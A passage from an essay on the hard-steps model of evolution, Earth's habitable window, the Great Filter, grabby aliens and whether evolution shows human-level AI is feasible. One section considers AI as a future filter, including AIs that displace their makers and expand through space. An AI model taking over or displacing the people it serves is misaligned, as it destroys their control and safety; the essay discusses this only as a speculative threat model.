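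The result also depends on what we infer from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains weight in proportion to the number of observers it implies. Intelligence then has to be fairly common, which rules out very slow transitions in the model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set this assumption aside because it also favours any theory with enough observers, however bizarre. A second, independent origin of one of the transitions would be more straightforward evidence, because it would show that this transition, at least, is not extraordinarily improbable.

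Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model has a problem when it includes other stars. A typical red dwarf shines for about a trillion years. If planets around red dwarfs were as suitable for life as Earth, hard steps would be completed there at least 10,000 times more often than here, and we would be very atypical observers. They therefore predict that something makes these planets far less habitable, which astronomers may be able to check. Compared with the lifetime of a red dwarf, we could count as early whatever happens to Earth's climate.

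### When the window opened

All these calculations count time from at least 4 Gyr ago. Mills and colleagues argue, mainly from oxygen levels, that Earth was long unfit for humans. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about 0.4 Gyr, or the last 9 per cent of Earth's history. Open fires need about 88 per cent. Animals and cells with nuclei also need some oxygen and probably could not have evolved before about 2.2 Gyr ago. On this account, there may have been no hard steps.

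The authors acknowledge that the record also looks much as Carter's model predicts. Five popular candidates for hard steps are spaced about 0.84 Gyr apart on average, and each seems to have happened only once. But there are other explanations for apparently single origins. The first lineage to succeed may have taken all the available space and kept out later ones, or the descendants of other successes may have died out without leaving recognisable traces. The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how the second could happen. It acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 0.1 Gyr ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done so. Only three photosynthetic species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised a second origin.

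These alternatives make it possible that the transitions were easy, without showing that they were. Mills and colleagues say that they have not falsified the hard-steps model.

Carter had answered an earlier version of the oxygen argument in 2007. He conceded that if outside causes had opened the window only about 1 Gyr ago, with another 1 Gyr to come, the estimate would return to his original one or two hard steps. But he thought it more plausible that life had produced the oxygen through a hard step of its own. Following Schopf, he suggested that sexual reproduction led to more varied organisms, whose buried remains locked away more carbon and so left more oxygen in the air. The wait for oxygen would then be part of the wait for hard steps, and the start of the window would not change.

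If Mills and colleagues are right about when the human window opened, a longer future matters more than it did in the original calculation. A window that opened 0.4 Gyr ago and closes in 1.86 Gyr is only 18 per cent over. A single hard step within it would finish this early 18 per cent of the time, and two would do so 3 per cent of the time. However, if the window opened because oxygen rose, it should close when oxygen falls. If that happens in about 1.05 Gyr, the figures rise to 28 and 8 per cent. Several hard steps since the rise of oxygen are therefore unlikely, but one remains quite possible. The calculation does not cover earlier hard steps.

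Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a similar case, in which land vertebrates became possible only when oxygen rose, which they dated to 0.8 Gyr ago, and intelligence became possible only after land vertebrates appeared. Short waiting times then fitted much better. However, more than 60 per cent of the probability remained on waits so long that intelligence had less than one chance in a trillion of evolving, again because the initial range included them.

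The disagreement therefore depends on whether the rise of oxygen was itself likely. Mills and colleagues cite models in which, once photosynthesis has evolved, the ordinary cycling of elements eventually raises oxygen to modern levels. They also accept that oxygen might rise more slowly on other planets, or never. If its rise on Earth was improbable, they write, a version of the hard-steps model would still hold, with geological steps in place of biological ones.

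If oxygen's rise was reliable, Carter's coincidence returns in another form. Oxygen took about 4 Gyr to reach modern levels, and the planet stays habitable for 5 or 6 Gyr, though nothing obvious links the two. One explanation, from Simpson, is that intelligence always takes about 4 Gyr and few planets stay habitable that long, so most observers live on planets that last only just long enough. For observers to arrive on average as far through their planet's habitable window as we did, the number of planets has to fall steeply as the window gets longer. With 1 Gyr left on Earth, it would have to fall as roughly the sixth power of the window's length, but with 1.86 Gyr left, something near the fourth power is enough. The longer future makes this explanation easier to accept. Intelligence could then be common on planets that stay habitable long enough, while still being rare among all planets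 that were ever habitable.

Observations of other planets could help decide between these accounts. Mills and colleagues expect that if there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Carter thought that finding photosynthetic life on many planets would be rather decisive evidence against five or six hard steps. Such a finding would not count against his two-step scenario, in which photosynthetic life is common and the hard steps come later.

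## What follows for the Great Filter, grabby aliens and AI

The number of hard steps also matters to arguments about whether civilisations usually survive, why we see no others, and whether engineers can build human-level AI.

### The filter behind us and the filter ahead

In his essay *The Great Filter*, Robin Hanson notes that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach. He therefore expects some descendants of an advanced civilisation to settle other planets, then other stars and galaxies. They would rearrange asteroids, starlight and perhaps whole galaxies in ways that astronomers could see. Yet lifeless physical processes explain what astronomers observe, so apparently none of the billion trillion ($10^{21}$) stars in our past universe has given rise to such an expansion.

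Hanson lists nine stages from dead matter to an expanding civilisation: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present state, and the expansion itself. Reaching at least one of them must be very improbable. We can roughly estimate how improbable the whole path is from the emptiness of space, so the easier our past was, the more of the filter lies ahead of us. Hanson concludes that evidence of life elsewhere would probably be bad news.

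Two hard steps can stop as many planets as five if they are hard enough, so a lower count need not be bad news. Part of the filter may also lie in what Hanson calls discrete steps, which succeed at once or never, such as the formation of the right kind of star system. These steps do not affect the timing, so we can't learn anything about them from the length of the window.

The number of hard steps does matter to someone with a settled view of how hard a typical step is. Suppose a hard step's average wait is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 10 Gyr and 10 billion Gyr. About one planet in $10^{26}$ would then complete five typical steps, which is more than enough to explain the empty sky. With two steps, one in 5 billion would succeed, and about half of the filter (counted in powers of ten) would have to lie elsewhere, possibly in our future. But the longer biosphere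 lifetime is only slight evidence for two steps over five, so it is only slight evidence that part of the filter lies ahead of us.

The longer lifetime estimates bear a little more on the origin of life, which looks easier if Earth has a long future. An easy origin would remove one candidate for the past filter, though later steps could still be hard enough to act as the filter.

### AI as a filter

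AI was an early candidate for a filter in our future. In 1996 a mailing-list member suggested that civilisations might collapse unless their AIs were benevolent and could contain ruthless systems. Hanson (1996) replied that if the filter lies ahead, our chance of starting an expansion is 1 in $10^{20}$, and we should become "obsessively focused" on finding and avoiding disasters.

An AI that displaced its makers could itself spread through space. In his 1998 essay, Hanson names self-reproducing machine intelligences as possible colonists, and their expansion should be as visible as any other civilisation's. The empty sky is therefore evidence against AIs that take over and expand, as well as against expanding biological civilisations.

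To explain much of the filter, AI would have to end almost every civilisation without expanding afterwards. If it destroyed 999 civilisations in every 1,000 and never expanded, it would account for only three of the 21 powers of ten. The danger from AI could therefore be very high without contributing much to the filter, and we can infer little about it from the empty sky.

An expanding AI might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that observations count against loud, galaxy-scale civilisations but do not rule out quiet expansion by machines. This weakens both the reply that we would have noticed an expanding AI and the case for a Great Filter, because a universe that looks empty might contain machines we haven't detected.

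Even quiet machines would matter if they kept new observers from arising. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculated how common such machines could be before they filled the universe. His model has no hard steps. Each galaxy has a constant chance per unit of time of launching a wave of self-spreading technology that travels outward at a fixed speed. If launches became possible 4.5 Gyr after the Big Bang, one launch per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by today if the waves travel at a tenth of the speed of light, or one per billion if they travel near the speed of light.

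Kipping points out that our existence doesn't imply that launches are rarer than that if we reason as random members of the observers who actually exist. Such observers could only arise in places the waves had not reached, however few those were.

The self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, gives a very different answer. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) explains that it favours a filter that comes after intelligence, because many civilisations like ours would then exist. Someone who initially gave a late filter a probability of only 0.1 per cent would end up favouring it over the view that intelligence is rare. Shulman and Bostrom also report Katja Grace's argument that the same reasoning should make AI capable of interstellar travel seem less likely, since such an AI could probably overcome whatever barriers stop other civilisations.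 They think the possibility that we live in a computer simulation may make her argument irrelevant. Either way, the choice of assumption matters far more to where we should expect the filter to be than whether there were two hard steps or five.

### Why humanity looks early

Grabby aliens are civilisations that expand fast, visibly change the space they occupy and keep others from arising there. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, modelled them with three parameters:

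- **How often they appear.** Humanity might become grabby within about ten million years, so the authors treat our date as a typical starting date for such a civilisation. This fixes the overall rate.
- **How fast they expand.** Slow expansion would leave large alien volumes visible in our sky. If expansion is nearly as fast as light, most places from which observers could see such a volume are already inside it. Since we see none, the authors infer a speed above half that of light.
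- **How steeply their numbers rise.** The chance that one has started in a given region by time $t$ grows as $t^n$, as in the hard-steps model.

They estimate the number of hard steps, $n$, from the 1.1 Gyr they assume Earth will remain habitable and the roughly 0.4 Gyr life took to appear. If the steps are evenly spaced over a 5.4 Gyr window, the first interval implies 3.9 steps and the second implies 12.5. They choose 6 as a middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

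If 1.86 Gyr remains, the first estimate falls to 2.3, but the second rises to 14.4 because 0.4 Gyr is a smaller part of the window. Bringing $n$ down to about 2 requires setting the second estimate aside, by treating the origin of life as easy, and replacing the 1.1 Gyr figure. That figure comes from Ozaki and Reinhard's work on oxygen, and longer-lived plants may not keep oxygen in the air. Even then, the value in the grabby-aliens model could be higher than 2. That value applies to regions the size of galaxies, where numbers usually rise more steeply than on a single planet, and it may include hard steps that came before Earth or still lie ahead.

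A high $n$ makes humanity look early because it favours planets that stay habitable for a long time. About 95 per cent of stars outlive the Sun, some by a factor of about 2,000. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to complete six hard steps, but only a hundred times as likely to complete two. If long-lived stars have habitable planets, most advanced life should appear in the distant future.

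Hanson and colleagues calculated what share of all advanced life would have arrived by now if no civilisation prevented others from arising. The answer depends on both $n$ and the longest time that any planet stays habitable:

| $n$ | Longest habitable lifetime | Share arriving by today |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 Gyr | below 10.6 per cent |
| 3 | 15 Gyr | below 10 per cent |
| 2 | 20 Gyr | below 8.4 per cent, or 12.4 per cent if heavier stars are much better hosts |

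Lowering $n$ from 6 to 2 doubles the planetary lifetime at which we look about equally early. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, the share is below 1 per cent for either value of $n$.

Between these extremes, $n$ makes a great difference. Hanson and colleagues approximate the number of planets with lifetimes up to $L$ as proportional to $\sqrt{L}$. Since the chance of intelligence on each grows as $L^n$, planets that last 10 Gyr or less account for a share of all civilisations equal to

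$$\left(\frac{10}{L_{\max}}\right)^{n+1/2},$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the longest habitable lifetime in Gyr. If that is 100 Gyr, the share is three in 10 million for six steps and three in 1,000 for two. We would still be unusual with two steps, but 10,000 times less so.

The same figures raise a problem for the grabby aliens argument. Hanson and colleagues estimate $n$ by treating Earth as typical of planets with similar windows, but they judge our earliness against civilisations on planets of every lifetime. If we also use that wider group to estimate $n$, our presence on a short-lived planet becomes evidence about $n$. With a lifetime limit of 100 Gyr and no grabby aliens, this evidence favours two steps over six by 10,000 to one. It is far stronger than the evidence from Earth's remaining window, but it depends entirely on long-lived planets being habitable.

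If grabby aliens will soon fill the universe, civilisations can't arise on long-lived planets in the distant future, and the date at which we appeared becomes ordinary. But our date is also fairly ordinary if few planets stay habitable much longer than Earth. If planets can stay habitable for at most 20 Gyr, those that last 10 Gyr or less would host about 18 per cent of civilisations if there are two hard steps, and 1 per cent if there are six. A longer future for Earth makes a small number of hard steps more plausible, so it slightly weakens the case for grabby aliens.

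The habitability of planets around small, long-lived stars matters more. These planets may suffer from stellar flares or lose their atmospheres, and many always have the same side facing their star. Hanson and colleagues reply that such objections assume life must develop much as it did on Earth. Ocean worlds, for instance, would avoid most of these problems.

If grabby aliens exist, a lower $n$ would spread out their starting dates, so each civilisation would fill more galaxies before meeting another. With $n = 6$ and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of estimates for the time until our descendants meet one runs from about 0.5 to 2.2 Gyr. Fewer hard steps would make the wait longer. With $n = 6$, we should expect at least one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one, and lower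 values of $n$ usually require a higher ratio.

Mills and colleagues challenge a basic assumption of the grabby aliens model, because without hard steps there may be no reason for the number of civilizations to rise as $t^n$. Kipping thinks this criticism has reduced the model's impact, and it is one reason he left hard steps out of his own model. His results show that rapid expansion could fill the universe even if Carter's model is wrong, but they don't show that humanity is early, so they can't replace the argument that grabby aliens explain when we appeared.

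### Does evolution show that AI is feasible?

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, among others, have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers probably can too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this argument leaves out observer selection. Even if only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life produced intelligence, everyone able to consider the argument would live on one that did.

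If evolution succeeded only by extraordinary luck, workable designs for intelligence may be too rare for engineers to find. Copying evolution on a computer would also take far more computation, because a programmer might have to simulate a vast number of planets before intelligence evolved on one. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous systems just once, within one year, would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, although shortcuts could reduce this greatly.

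Under the hard-steps model, this luck is unlikely to have been spread over many separate steps. With seven steps and 1.1 Gyr remaining, only 21 per cent of planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. With 1.86 Gyr remaining, this falls to about 8 per cent. A longer window strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that evolution did not depend on hundreds of improbable steps. They also infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

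For AI, it matters when the steps occurred. Programmers have no need to reinvent the cell, but they may need to reproduce whatever was difficult about the evolution of brains. Suppose the last of $n$ hard steps happened now. The other $n - 1$ are then equally likely to fall anywhere in the past 4.4 Gyr, and the chance that none fell in the last 0.6 Gyr, roughly the age of animals, is

$$\left(1-\frac{0.6}{4.4}\right)^{n-1}.$$

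The chance that the evolution of animal brains before humans did not depend on a hard step is about 56 per cent if there were five hard steps and 86 per cent if there were two. But a longer remaining lifetime for the biosphere is only weak evidence that there were two rather than five. Someone who starts with even odds between two and five would put the chance of no such dependence at 69 per cent if the biosphere has 1 Gyr left and 72 per cent if it has 1.86 Gyr left.

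We also can't learn anything about the last step from the calculation, because it assumes that this step happened now. If that step was the development of human-level intelligence, which AI developers want to reproduce, it could have been extraordinarily improbable.

Other animals provide better evidence about the period before it. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and tool use, as did crows and elephants on separate branches. In slides on the same subject, Shulman concludes that reaching this level took no hard step much after the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. From there, human-level intelligence may have been fairly easy to reach, or it may have required one more hard step. The common ancestor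 may also have happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to build on, and observer selection would hide that luck. The length of Earth's future does not help decide between these possibilities.

The abilities of AI systems are now more direct evidence about feasibility. By 2026 AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove, and it often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Engineers achieved this without rerunning evolution, so how lucky evolution was on Earth now matters much less for judging what they can build.
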